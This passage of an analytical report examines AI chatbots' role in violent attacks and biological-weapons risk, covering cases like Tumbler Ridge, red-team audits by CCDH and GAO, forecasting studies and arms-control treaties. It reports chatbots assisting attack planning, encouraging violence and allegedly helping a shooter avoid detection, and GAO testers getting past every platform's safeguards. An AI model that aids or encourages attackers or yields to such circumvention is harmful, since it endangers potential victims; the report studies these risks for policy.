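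A chatbot might give an attacker information, help turn it into a plan, or encourage the attacker (or at least fail to discourage them). A search engine is a good substitute for a chatbot that only supplies facts, but it can't revise a plan or hold a conversation with someone who describes wanting to kill people.

### Attacks in 2025

On New Year's Day 2025, a US Army Special Forces soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas and died by suicide. Sheriff Kevin McMahill said the soldier had asked ChatGPT about explosives and about buying supplies, according to CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say*. OpenAI did not dispute this, and told Scripps News and other outlets that ChatGPT had given information already available on the internet, along with warnings against harmful or illegal activities. The soldier's use of ChatGPT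 is therefore well established. McMahill called it a "game changer", which seems too strong, since a Special Forces soldier was better placed than most people to find this information and ChatGPT may only have saved him time.

In April 2025, a gunman killed two people and injured six at Florida State University. A year later, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI after prosecutors reviewed the accused student's conversations with ChatGPT. According to the public radio station WYSU (2026), Uthmeier said the student had sought advice on weapons and timing. "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," he said in his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*.

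There is little doubt that the conversations took place, but Uthmeier's interpretation of them is an accusation, and he is also suing OpenAI in a civil case. In October 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss three other lawsuits over the shooting. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that the company argued chatbots aren't liable when criminals use factual information. That argument is fairly strong if ChatGPT only answered questions about weapons, but weaker if it helped the student plan the shooting.

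The evidence is thinner for the May 2025 bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, which killed the bomber and damaged buildings over several blocks. The Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* describes charges against a second man for supplying large quantities of a chemical used in explosives. Investigators also allege that one of the two men used a chatbot to research explosives. According to Fox News' *Large explosion occurs outside Palm Springs fertility clinic*, the US attorney said the men had spent about two weeks together running experiments in a garage. They could have learned a lot from those experiments without a chatbot, so its contribution is very hard to judge.

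Also in May 2025, a 16-year-old in Finland stabbed three classmates after using a chatbot for months to refine a manifesto and a plan. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* takes this account from the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, a research group, rather than directly from the police. If the account is accurate, the attacker used the chatbot more for editing than for finding facts.

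### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

The case with the most public detail is the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026. An 18-year-old killed eight people, including five children at a secondary school, and then herself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had flagged and banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police. CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reported that she also had a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the police had named her. OpenAI has confirmed these facts about the accounts.

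Survivors, victims' relatives and the government of British Columbia are suing in California over what ChatGPT told her. In an amended complaint of 8 December 2026, the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT gave her advice on firearms and mass killing, helped her avoid further detection and encouraged her. The Associated Press describes these allegations in ABC News' *ChatGPT helped school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (2026).

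The complaint quotes the chat logs, so the quotations are probably accurate, but the plaintiffs chose them from a much larger record. According to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026), OpenAI told the court in its defence that ChatGPT had declined more than 1,800 prompts and urged seeking professional help in more than 500 messages. It also said that more than 10,000 messages did not mention the school or any plaintiff.

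A chatbot can decline 1,800 requests and still give dangerous answers to others, so these numbers don't refute the allegations. They might even hurt OpenAI's case, because if many of the declined requests concerned violence, the company had an unusually clear warning about this user.

US prosecutors have charged a woman in Washington State with conspiracy, alleging that she chatted with the attacker for months, advised her and agreed not to call the police. If that is true, any influence ChatGPT had on the attacker will be difficult to separate from the woman's. The court has not yet ruled on OpenAI's liability. In February 2027, it will hear the company's request to dismiss the case against it.

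Whether an ordinary search would have given the attackers the same help depends on what they used the chatbot for.

| Attack | General subject of the conversations | Would a search have given the same help? |
|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | Explosives and purchases | Probably |
| Florida State University | Weapons and timing | Probably for the facts, less clearly for any planning advice |
| Palm Springs | Explosives | Probably for general facts |
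| Finland | A manifesto and a plan | Only in part, since a search engine doesn't edit |
| Tumbler Ridge | Firearms, mass killing and avoiding detection | Perhaps for some facts, but not for the alleged encouragement |

These are judgements, because nobody appears to have tested the question for any of the five attacks. Investigators could test it by giving the attacker's questions to people who have only a search engine and comparing what they find, and how quickly, with what the chatbot supplied. This would not measure the effect of the chatbot's encouragement, which someone looking for it might also get from an internet forum or, as prosecutors allege in the Tumbler Ridge case, from another person.

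### Plots since then

Montreal police arrested a teenager in August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack, and allege that the teenager may have used AI to plan it. The case appears in *Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026), an analysis by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a Dutch research institute. By ICCT's count, terrorists and other extremists in Europe and North America have used generative AI in at least eleven plots since the start of 2025.

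Eleven plots in nearly two years is a small number, but it is a minimum because it covers only two regions and leaves out attackers who had no extremist motive. ICCT also cites a Cambridge University project that interviewed militants from the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram, who said they used chatbots a lot to improve their operations. Such interviews can uncover use that never appears in Western court records, but militants may exaggerate how advanced they are.

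### Audits by researchers posing as attackers

In November and December 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning nonprofit, worked with CNN to test how chatbots respond to people who seem to be planning violence. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, the testers posed as 13-year-old boys and tested ten chatbots on 18 scenarios, including school shootings, political assassinations and bombings. CCDH recorded how often the responses gave "actionable assistance" and how often they discouraged violence.

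Across all ten chatbots, about 75% of responses gave assistance and 12% discouraged violence. Perplexity assisted in every response and Meta AI in 97%. Only Anthropic's Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time. Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, encouraged violence seven times.

Claude discouraged violence in 76% of its responses, which accounts for most of the 12% average across the ten chatbots. If each chatbot gave the same number of responses, the other nine discouraged violence in about 5% of theirs. Gizmodo describes My AI as a wrapper around ChatGPT, yet ChatGPT itself assisted in more than half of its responses. If that description is right, how a company sets up its product can matter as much as the underlying model.

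Meta said it had fixed the problem, and OpenAI said it had since introduced new models. Google made a more substantial objection. According to The Star's *Study says AI chatbots help plot attacks* (2026), Google said that the testers had used an older version of Gemini, and that the current one had handled the vast majority of the prompts appropriately, giving would-be attackers nothing useful that they couldn't also find in a library or on the open web.

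Google and CCDH could both be right, since CCDH measured whether chatbots would help and Google was talking about whether that help added anything. CCDH's audit can't show that it did, because CCDH reported no baseline of testers with only a search engine. But Google's reply doesn't address whether chatbots discourage violence. A chatbot that simply answers a 13-year-old who seems to be planning a shooting misses a chance to intervene, even if every fact in its answer is available in a library.

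Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet, sent more than 2,300 requests to 27 models. It judged that 32% of the requests produced "genuinely usable" information, according to the German broadcaster DW. ICCT instead reports that a third of the models gave helpful responses in the same test. ICCT's version would be much more reassuring, because it would mean that two thirds of the models gave none, whereas under DW's version almost every model might have helped some of the time.

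In the spring of 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested more determined misuse of the four most used platforms, Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports the results. GAO randomly assigned two platforms to a scenario about a bombing and two to one about an attack on the electrical grid. Each platform produced, in under 12 hours, information that GAO considered sufficient to plan and carry out an attack. Every platform's safeguards responded at some point by refusing, removing information or suspending an account, but GAO's staff got around them each time with common techniques.

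GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance of locations and interviews with experts, which makes its judgement more credible than one based only on reading the answers. But it did not carry out the attacks or report what the same staff could have planned without AI. It also ran only one scenario per platform and did not reveal which platform produced which plan, so readers can't use its results to rank the companies. Officials from the four companies generally said they would keep improving safety.

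In the CCDH audit, Claude did best at discouraging violence, but GAO got an attack plan from it too. These results are compatible because safeguards that work on a teenager who asks openly may fail against an adult who spends hours trying to get past them. Safeguards that stop only open requests are still valuable, because some attackers are impulsive, young or careless.

### When a company should tell the police

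When OpenAI reviewed the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account in June 2025, its rule was to contact the police only about "credible and imminent planning". OpenAI says its human reviewers found none. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's threat specialists recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and that the company twice refused, partly to protect its reputation and valuation. OpenAI denies that motive and says its chief executive, Sam Altman, was not involved in the decision. Altman apologised in April 2026 for the failure to alert the police.

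The strongest argument for reporting more users is that a company may be the only one to see a warning. A ban can't replace a report, because a banned user can open another account, as this attacker did. Requiring a threat to be imminent also works poorly for attacks that people plan over months. The shooting came about eight months after the ban, so OpenAI could have been wrong not to report the account even if it correctly judged in June that nothing was imminent.

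False alarms are the main practical argument against a lower threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of a chatbot's 100 million users are planning an attack. An automated system that flags 90 of them and 0.1% of everyone else would also flag about 100,000 harmless people. Reporting everyone it flagged would overwhelm the police with useless tips.

Human review changes this a good deal. If reviewers reported 80% of the real planners and cleared 99% of the harmless users, police would receive reports on 72 planners and about 1,000 other people. About one report in 15 would concern a real planner, which police could plausibly handle. The false-alarm argument is therefore strong against automatic reporting but much weaker against reporting people whom trained reviewers consider dangerous. If the plaintiffs are right about the rejected recommendation, trained reviewers had already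 judged the Tumbler Ridge account dangerous.

Privacy is harder to quantify. People tell chatbots things they might not tell a friend, including violent thoughts they don't intend to act on. If they expect a conversation to reach the police, some will stop talking, and the chatbot can no longer direct them to help. A visit from armed officers can be traumatic for someone in a mental health crisis, and OpenAI has cited this kind of distress as a reason for caution. More determined users might also switch to an open-weight model.

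These drawbacks are a good reason to limit what companies report, to whom and on what evidence, but they don't justify waiting until an attack is imminent. A reasonable rule might require a human reviewer to find both a serious intention to hurt people and some sign of preparation, such as a target or an attempt to get a weapon. OpenAI has moved in roughly this direction. *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account* reports that the company told Canadian officials in February 2026 that it had made its criteria more flexible and would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered it today.

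Companies could settle part of this dispute by publishing how many users they refer to police, and police could record how many of those referrals uncover a weapon, lead to a criminal charge or do neither. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether the new criteria mostly identify dangerous people or send officers to the homes of harmless ones.

Attacks also raise the question of what companies should hand over afterwards. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, says OpenAI refused to give the province the attacker's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). OpenAI says it gave the police information about the second account. The arguments about false alarms are weak once the attacker has been identified, but the logs may still contain private information about other people and details that could help an imitator.

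### Why a list of cases can't show a rise in violence

The number of attackers who consult chatbots would grow as more people use them, even if chatbots had no effect on violence. Engadget cites a Pew Research survey in which 64% of American teenagers said they had used a chatbot. If teenage attackers were no different from other teenagers, about two in three would have used one. A list of attackers who used chatbots is therefore not evidence that chatbots make people violent, just as a list of attackers who used search engines would not be evidence that search engines do.

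Police and journalists also look for chatbot use more often now that they know it makes news. An attacker who searched the web for the same information gets less attention. A list of attacks also leaves out anyone whom a chatbot talked out of violence. We don't know whether there are many such people or almost none.

A better starting point would be a complete count of attacks and serious plots over many years, using the same definition throughout and including those with no link to AI. Such a count might reveal a large effect but could easily miss a modest one. Suppose a country had an average of 20 such attacks a year before chatbots and 24 afterwards. The yearly total would typically vary by four or five through chance alone. By a standard formula, it would take about 22 years of data from before chatbots and another 22 from after to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Detecting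 a doubling to 40 would take little more than a year of data from each period.

Even a clear rise in attacks could have other causes, such as changes in politics, access to guns or mental health care. Researchers would therefore also need to know which sources each attacker used, and investigators would have to check every case for searches, forums and chatbots in the same way. If chatbots were only replacing search engines, chatbots would appear in a larger share of cases and search engines in a smaller share, while the number of attacks stayed about the same.

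To estimate the chatbots' effect, researchers would need to compare attackers with similar people who did not attack. Companies hold some of the necessary records, including which users discussed violence and how the chatbot responded. With strict privacy protections, independent researchers could link those records to later arrests. A correlation would not by itself show that chatbots contributed to attacks, because people who already intend to attack are more likely to ask for help.

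If a chatbot company introduced stronger safeguards for a randomly chosen half of its users first, researchers could check whether fewer people in that half went on to commit violence. Attacks are so rare that even a very large company might see too few to compare, so researchers would probably have to count more common outcomes, such as threats or weapons arrests, which are imperfect substitutes. Withholding the safeguards from the other half would also be hard to justify if the company already had good reason to think they would save lives.

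## Expert forecasts and estimates of overall risk

Biological attacks are much rarer than shootings and bombings, and no terrorist is known to have started an epidemic, so experts can't estimate the probability by counting past cases and have to reason about attacks that have never happened. Anterola and colleagues contrast this with computer security, where analysts can draw on decades of recorded breaches. Experiments don't supply the probability either, because they measure how well people do a task set by a researcher, not how many people would attempt a real attack.

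Some researchers ask forecasters for the probability directly. Others break an attack into steps, estimate each one and multiply. Both methods depend on judgement.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's study

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2025, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. The institute calls it the largest study of expert views on how LLMs might enable the use of biological weapons. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The institute asked participants for the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that probability would change if AI reached certain abilities by early 2026.

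The median expert estimate of the risk was 0.3% a year at baseline and 1.5% a year if a model matched the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Over ten years, these risks compound to about 3% and about 14%.

Most participants expected models to take until after 2030 to match that team. The institute, working with SecureBio, found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Models had probably also met a second condition, which was strong performance on long written questions about creating biological threats.

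A more demanding condition, that AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, is far from being met. In the Active Site laboratory trial, only about 5% of novices with access to AI models completed the core tasks, and they worked with an easier virus. The median expert put the yearly risk under this condition at 1.25%, or 0.4% with strong safeguards, which would remove about nine tenths of the added risk. But the 0.4% estimate assumes much stronger safeguards than exist today. Leading models would have to be closed and resistant to attempts to get round their refusals, and major economies would have to require DNA companies to screen customers and orders. Open-weight models are now only months behind the best closed ones, and GAO's staff got past the safeguards of all four platforms they tested.

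The condition attached to the 1.5% forecast has been met, but this doesn't establish that the risk is now 1.5%. The median expert gave a higher risk if a model achieved the test score (1.5%) than if half of non-experts could make influenza (1.25%), although the second would be far more dangerous. The difference may be noise, but the two estimates shouldn't be close. Perhaps the experts assumed that a model with such a score would also be advanced in many other ways, which would have been reasonable if the score had arrived in the 2030s, as they expected.

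A later survey also counts against the 1.5% estimate. After o3's result, Parry and colleagues asked the 77 forecasters of the Active Site trial to estimate the probability of an outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median was still 0.3%. The two surveys had different respondents and slightly different questions, but a fivefold increase should have shown in the median.

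The forecasts also varied widely around the median. A quarter of the forecasters gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. When 65 of the forecasters answered again after learning the trial's result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. Their answers were also closer together, but they had seen each other's forecasts by then, so the agreement doesn't show that they had become more accurate.

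Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how the results of a future trial would affect their estimates. If 25% of people with models succeeded, compared with 5% of those without, the median forecast for an outbreak was 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it was 1.3%. The forecasters expected a tenfold rise in success, from 5% to 50%, to raise the risk only about fourfold, presumably because most people who could make a virus would never want to.

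We have little basis for judging how good these forecasts are. Forecasters in the first study underestimated how quickly models would improve on the virology test, while those in the second overestimated how much models would help in the laboratory. The epidemic forecast is nearly impossible to check, because a risk of 1.5% a year means one such epidemic about every 67 years, and 0.3% means one about every 333 years. If none occurs in 2028, we will have learned almost nothing about which figure was closer.

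### Multiplying the steps of an attack

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, set out a general version of the step-by-step approach, known as a risk chain model. If an attack has *n* steps, the chance of completing it is

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each *p* is the chance of completing one step. Sandberg and Nelson treat the steps as independent and let each *p* depend on how powerful the actor is, with a chance near zero for the weakest actors and near one for the strongest. They also assume that weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones.

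As an invented example, suppose that 100,000 weak actors each have a 10% chance of completing an ordinary step, and 10 strong actors each have a 90% chance of completing any step. In the last two rows, one step is so hard that weak actors complete it only 0.1% of the time.

| Steps in the chain | Expected successes, weak actors | Expected successes, strong actors |
|---|---|---|
| Five ordinary steps | 1 | 5.9 |
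| Three ordinary steps | 100 | 7.3 |
| Five steps, one very hard | 0.01 | 5.9 |
| Three steps, one very hard | 1 | 7.3 |

In Sandberg and Nelson's model, if an attack takes five ordinary steps, a successful attacker is probably a strong actor, even though there are 10,000 times as many weak ones. If AI made two of those steps trivial, weak actors would become the main danger. Sandberg and Nelson also find that the most difficult step is what mainly limits actors. Montague (2023), in a reply, considers the possibility that one step is much harder than the rest. In the table, removing two easier steps then makes weak actors 100 times as successful but still leaves them well behind the strong ones. The dispute over tacit knowledge matters so much because it is partly about whether laboratory work is much harder than the other steps.

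Small uncertainties in each factor become large ones in the product. Suppose five factors multiply to 0.1%, and we are 90% sure of each to within a factor of three. If all five were off by a factor of three in the same direction, the product would be off by a factor of 3⁵, or 243, and the true figure would be about 0.0004% or 24%. Errors usually cancel partly. If they are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for the product is about 12-fold either way, from roughly 0.009% to 1.2%. The average is about 0.3%, three times the middle estimate, because the high values are much further from the middle than the low ones, and it is the better figure for planning for average losses.

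Modellers usually use a computer to combine estimates of the factors that contribute to a risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* sets out an approach in which experts estimate how evidence such as a benchmark score would change each factor. A program then draws a random value for every factor, combines the values, and repeats this many times to produce a range of risk estimates. The method accounts for the experts' uncertainty but can't correct a mistake they all share.

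Righetti's estimate for a lone attacker with a hypothetical future AI has a nearly ninetyfold range. Righetti asked six subject experts and five superforecasters to review the model behind it and give their own numbers. The reviewers' median estimate of the yearly probability of an epidemic rose from 0.1% without the AI to 0.6% with it, while Righetti's rose from 0.15% to 1.0%. Their estimate of expected deaths per year rose from 2,000 to 8,000, and Righetti's from 2,000 to 14,000. The death figures are averages over many years with no deaths and a rare year with perhaps millions.

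The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the reviewers had seen the report and worked within Righetti's structure. Righetti points out that two analysts using similar models of nuclear terrorism reached vastly different conclusions. The estimate also excludes states and accidents, so it covers a narrower range of risks than the Forecasting Research Institute's estimate.

Treating the steps as independent can cause a large error. In the internet-only group of the Active Site trial, 55% of people grew cells, 18% joined DNA and 12% produced the virus. Multiplying these rates predicts that 1.2% would complete all three tasks, but 6.6% did, more than five times as many, because people who were good at one task tended to be good at the others. Modellers can avoid this error by estimating the success rate at each step only among people who completed the earlier ones, but that information is rarely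 available.

A fixed chain of steps also poorly describes an opponent who can adapt. The National Academies, in *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, warned that probability trees alone are not enough to model terrorism. Someone who fails at a step may try again, find a way around it, or choose a different weapon.

### What past weapons programmes suggest

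A few groups have attempted the whole chain. Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult with trained scientists among its members, tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s and, as far as anyone knows, killed nobody with them. It had more success with chemical weapons, killing more than a dozen people in a nerve agent attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The Soviet Union had far more money and thousands of staff, yet its researchers found it very hard to produce new strains of bacteria, according to a history cited in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024).

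Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book covers these two programmes and the American, Iraqi and South African ones. According to a review on Eukaryote Writes Blog, she concludes that all five achieved little militarily for what they cost, largely because of how people worked together. Practical knowledge stays with the people who did the work, so a project suffers when separate teams handle its stages. Secrecy makes this worse, since senior managers have to take results on trust and subordinates can steal from the programme. The reviewer was inclined to believe this but had not checked the history.

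Whether the Soviet programme achieved little is debatable. Anthrax that leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk in 1979 killed more than 60 people, so the programme had made something lethal. Organisation also matters less to someone who already works in the right laboratory. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, and federal investigators concluded that a single government scientist had sent them.

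AI might weaken the organisational barrier more than the financial one. A chatbot doesn't provide premises or equipment, but if one person with a model can do the work of several specialists, fewer people have to keep the secret. But someone working alone has no colleague to notice when the chatbot's advice is wrong, and wrong advice held back many of the novices in the Active Site trial. We can't tell from history which effect would be larger, because few programmes are known and others may have gone undiscovered.

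### Do present models already raise the risk?

People who believe that current models already raise the risk need to show only some increase, so their position is easier to defend than it might seem. Models outscore virologists on difficult questions, and novices who use them answer biology questions far more accurately. Even in the laboratory trial, models probably helped a little. State-linked specialists already use them for dual-use research. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites a warning from an international group of experts that AI's improvement at tasks such as pathogen design is reducing the expertise needed for biological misuse.

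This is a good argument that the risk has gone up, but it doesn't show that the increase is large, because almost all the evidence concerns knowledge and planning.

Peppin and colleagues made the best-known sceptical case in December 2024. They reviewed four studies of whether LLMs help people plan a biological attack. One had no internet-only group for comparison, and none of the other three had reported a clearly significant effect. The same consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, had been involved in all three. They also found no study that connected better information to success at later stages, and cited estimates that just 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials. (Righetti's later baseline is 89,000, which shows how uncertain even the more countable factors are.)

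They were sceptical of biological design tools for different reasons. Researchers had found that structures predicted by AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein model, worked less well than experimentally measured ones for some drug design. The data needed to train better tools is expensive and often proprietary, so they expected progress to be slow and uneven. They also knew of no case of anyone using such a tool to cause real harm.

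Peppin and colleagues concluded that AI's biological harms were "a future risk rather than an immediate threat", but added that dismissing the danger would be irresponsible. Several of them worked for the AI developers Cohere and Mistral, which might benefit from lighter rules, but their criticisms of the studies are sound. Their conclusion that LLMs did not meaningfully increase the risk is less well supported, because the trials were too small to rule out a modest effect.

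Evidence since 2024 has weakened the sceptics' argument that AI adds little to the information already available online. Anthropic's planning trial and the large study of novices at a computer both found substantial gains over the internet alone. The evidence is more favourable to the sceptics' argument about the steps beyond getting information, because the one large laboratory trial found no significant benefit. That result also counts against the strongest claims about AI's risks, though it is already dated.

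Evo's working phage genomes show that design tools can do more than Peppin and colleagues' account of their weaknesses suggests. But *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports that experts saw continued refinement but no fundamental shift in early 2026. Large biological models still struggled with cases unlike their training data, including the effects of mutations in viruses. Of the sceptics' arguments, the call to study the whole chain has held up best, and researchers have barely begun that work.

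### The international assessments

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* takes a position between the two sides. It concludes that general-purpose AI can give detailed help relevant to biological and chemical weapons, and that controlled studies and new benchmarks suggest this help goes substantially beyond what the internet provides. It also says that larger studies are needed to confirm this and that there is still substantial uncertainty about how much AI raises the overall risk, and it gives no probability of an attack.

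According to the report, the main gap in the evidence is how to get from AI capabilities to estimates of risk. Researchers usually test one tool at a time, while a real project might combine several, so the report leaves open whether such tests overstate or understate the danger. The gap is harder to close because researchers who study AI help with weapons, or publish their results, might inadvertently break national security laws or a treaty, and because much of the relevant data on states is classified.

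The report covers evidence published before December 2025, so it mentions the Active Site trial only as a study awaiting results. Those results probably wouldn't have changed the overall judgement much, since the report already described evidence of real-world uplift as mixed.

No newer edition of the Safety Report appears to have come out, but the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* in July 2026. Its central warning is that current safeguards can't keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel and also chaired the Safety Report, said that scientists can't promise that more capable AI won't lead to catastrophe, whether through its own actions or through people who misuse it (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). His statement would be true whether the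 yearly risk of an epidemic were 0.01% or 1%, so it doesn't narrow the forecasters' estimates, which span an even wider range.

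## How the findings are used in arms control and security policy

Diplomats and regulators have to write rules while experts still disagree about the size of the risk. They start from the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which are decades older than today's AI models.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

Countries that join the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. The ban depends on purpose rather than on a list of organisms, so a vaccine laboratory may keep a virus that would be banned in a weapons programme. It applies to agents "whatever their origin or method of production", which would include an AI-designed virus. At the convention's Seventh Review Conference in 2011, members reaffirmed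 that the ban covers advances in other relevant sciences as well as biology. They also treated any use of biological agents or toxins without a peaceful purpose as a violation.

Some analysts think new technology has made this definition outdated. NTI's *Redefining Biological Weapons* (2025) argues that it focuses too much on diseases of people, animals and plants, and should also cover harm to infrastructure and threats that combine biology with cyberattacks. NTI's *The INTENT Framework* (2025) instead finds the definition flexible enough for new technology and argues that the treaty's weakness is the difficulty of proving malicious intent. That seems right for AI-designed pathogens, because making a pandemic weapon is already illegal, but other countries may be unable to show that a laboratory is doing it.

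Anthropic could not tell whether the chikungunya research on its systems was meant for a weapon, even though it had access to the users' conversations. An international inspector would have to answer the same question, usually without that access.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Its members negotiated a binding verification system in the 1990s, but the talks collapsed in 2001. A country that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. On 7 December 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the convention has no way to verify compliance and no permanent body to assess new science, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

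### What the working group could change

Guterres was addressing a working group that has been trying to fix both problems since 2023. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which negotiators have since revised, proposed a scientific advisory mechanism in two parts. A group open to experts from every member country would meet for four days a year, and a committee of up to 25 of those experts would meet for six days. They would serve as individuals and give advice but make no decisions.

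The draft is much more modest on verification. It would set up another working group to develop measures, possibly including binding ones, and report to the review conference after next, due in 2032, so even complete success in December 2026 would leave the convention without inspectors for years.

Success was also far from certain. By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the text either formally or informally, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by the analyst Richard Guthrie. The talks were further from finished than that figure suggests, because these agreements all lapse if the whole report fails, and on the first day delegates declined to confirm several paragraphs that they had accepted informally. The remaining text included some of the oldest disputes, such as how far countries may restrict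 exports of biological goods. The group works by consensus and had only five days left, from 7 to 11 December. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the conference that created the group, warned that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding".

A new scientific body would improve on current practice. The International Science Council (2025) notes that the convention has relied on ad hoc panels and occasional submissions from national delegations. Diplomats also learn about AI from optional briefings. In February 2026, UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, held one called *Navigating frontier artificial intelligence*, with speakers from the EU's AI Office, Cambridge University and two nonprofits.

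In August, negotiators agreed that the open group should report to members every year. Anthropic made five separate judgements about its models and novel weapons between February and November 2026, so an annual report would often describe models that developers had already replaced. It could still help a diplomat decide whether to support DNA screening, which requires knowing the trend and how good the evidence is, but not the newest model's score. Capacity may be a bigger worry. The convention's support unit has four staff, and the draft would increase that to seven. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) cautions that new bodies will matter only if members have the money, expertise and political support to use them.

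AI could also make verification harder. The International Science Council's *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) describes pathogen lists and facility inspections as increasingly inadequate. Design work on a computer leaves little for an inspector to see, though someone still has to grow the organism and turn it into a weapon. UNIDIR (2026) reports on a project by the nonprofit VERTIC and King's College London that mapped routes to hypothetical biological weapons and the visible signs of each. The information countries now volunteer under the convention did not capture all of those signs. Repeating the exercise for a team that uses AI would show which signs disappear, and would be more useful for verifying the treaty than another benchmark score.

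### Chemical and autonomous weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has an inspectorate (the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, or OPCW) and a standing scientific advisory board. Countries declare relevant chemicals and facilities, and inspectors check them. The ban covers any toxic chemical intended for a prohibited purpose, even if it is not on the treaty's lists, so it also covers new ones created with a design tool.

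The board's AI group started work in January 2025, after a conference in Rabat (OPCW, 2025), and published its findings in March 2026. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that tools for designing molecules and planning their synthesis could reduce the expertise and time needed to make toxic chemicals. It gives particular attention to automated laboratories that people can operate remotely. If a project needs fewer skilled people on site, inspectors may lose some of the signs they now look for. The group recommends that the OPCW study these laboratories with the companies that build them, run exercises, and develop indicators of AI misuse to share with member countries.

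The group relied on its members, the OPCW's staff and invited experts. Experiments only partly support its warning about expertise. In the trial by Gupta and colleagues, an AI model improved the operational side of novices' chemical plans but not the science. The warning is probably better founded for trained chemists, who can judge what a design tool proposes, but no published trial has tested this.

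AI may also help the inspectors. The group suggests using it to search old declarations, flag inconsistencies and study satellite images before a visit, with a person checking the results. An inspectorate can adopt such tools fairly quickly, but the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has no inspectorate.

Separate UN talks deal with autonomous weapons, which can select and attack a target without further human intervention. A group of government experts has been drafting possible rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, with a mandate to report to the treaty's 2026 review conference. The central question is how much human control the law should require. Negotiators can learn little about this from Anthropic's drone simulations, because in the strike test someone had already pointed out the target vehicle. The low hit rates against camouflaged and moving vehicles are more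 relevant to whether cheap systems of this kind could reliably distinguish a lawful target from anything else. The Russian drone team that Anthropic caught was apparently not a state entity, so a treaty would affect it only through Russian law.

### Whether a new agreement is realistic

One argument for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons is that both epidemics and downloaded models cross borders. If one country makes its developers restrict help with biology and another allows unrestricted open-weight models, people in both countries can use the unrestricted ones. Even rival governments share an interest in preventing a pandemic because it would harm them all, and the United States and the Soviet Union both supported the Biological Weapons Convention during the Cold War.

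An agreement that only banned using AI to make biological weapons would add almost nothing, because those weapons are already illegal however they are made. A useful agreement would have to go further, for example by setting common tests for models before release, requiring countries to warn each other about serious misuse, or establishing a minimum standard for screening DNA orders.

In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, James Lewis (2026) dismisses calls for such an agreement as "disconnected from reality". He sets three conditions for a deal. First, leaders must share a sense of the threat, as American and Soviet leaders did after the Cuban missile crisis. Second, all sides must want to address it, and he thinks China and Russia are unwilling to discuss AI's risks seriously with the United States. Third, the talks must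 have few participants, so he rules out starting at the UN. He also suspects that China might join mainly to slow American progress.

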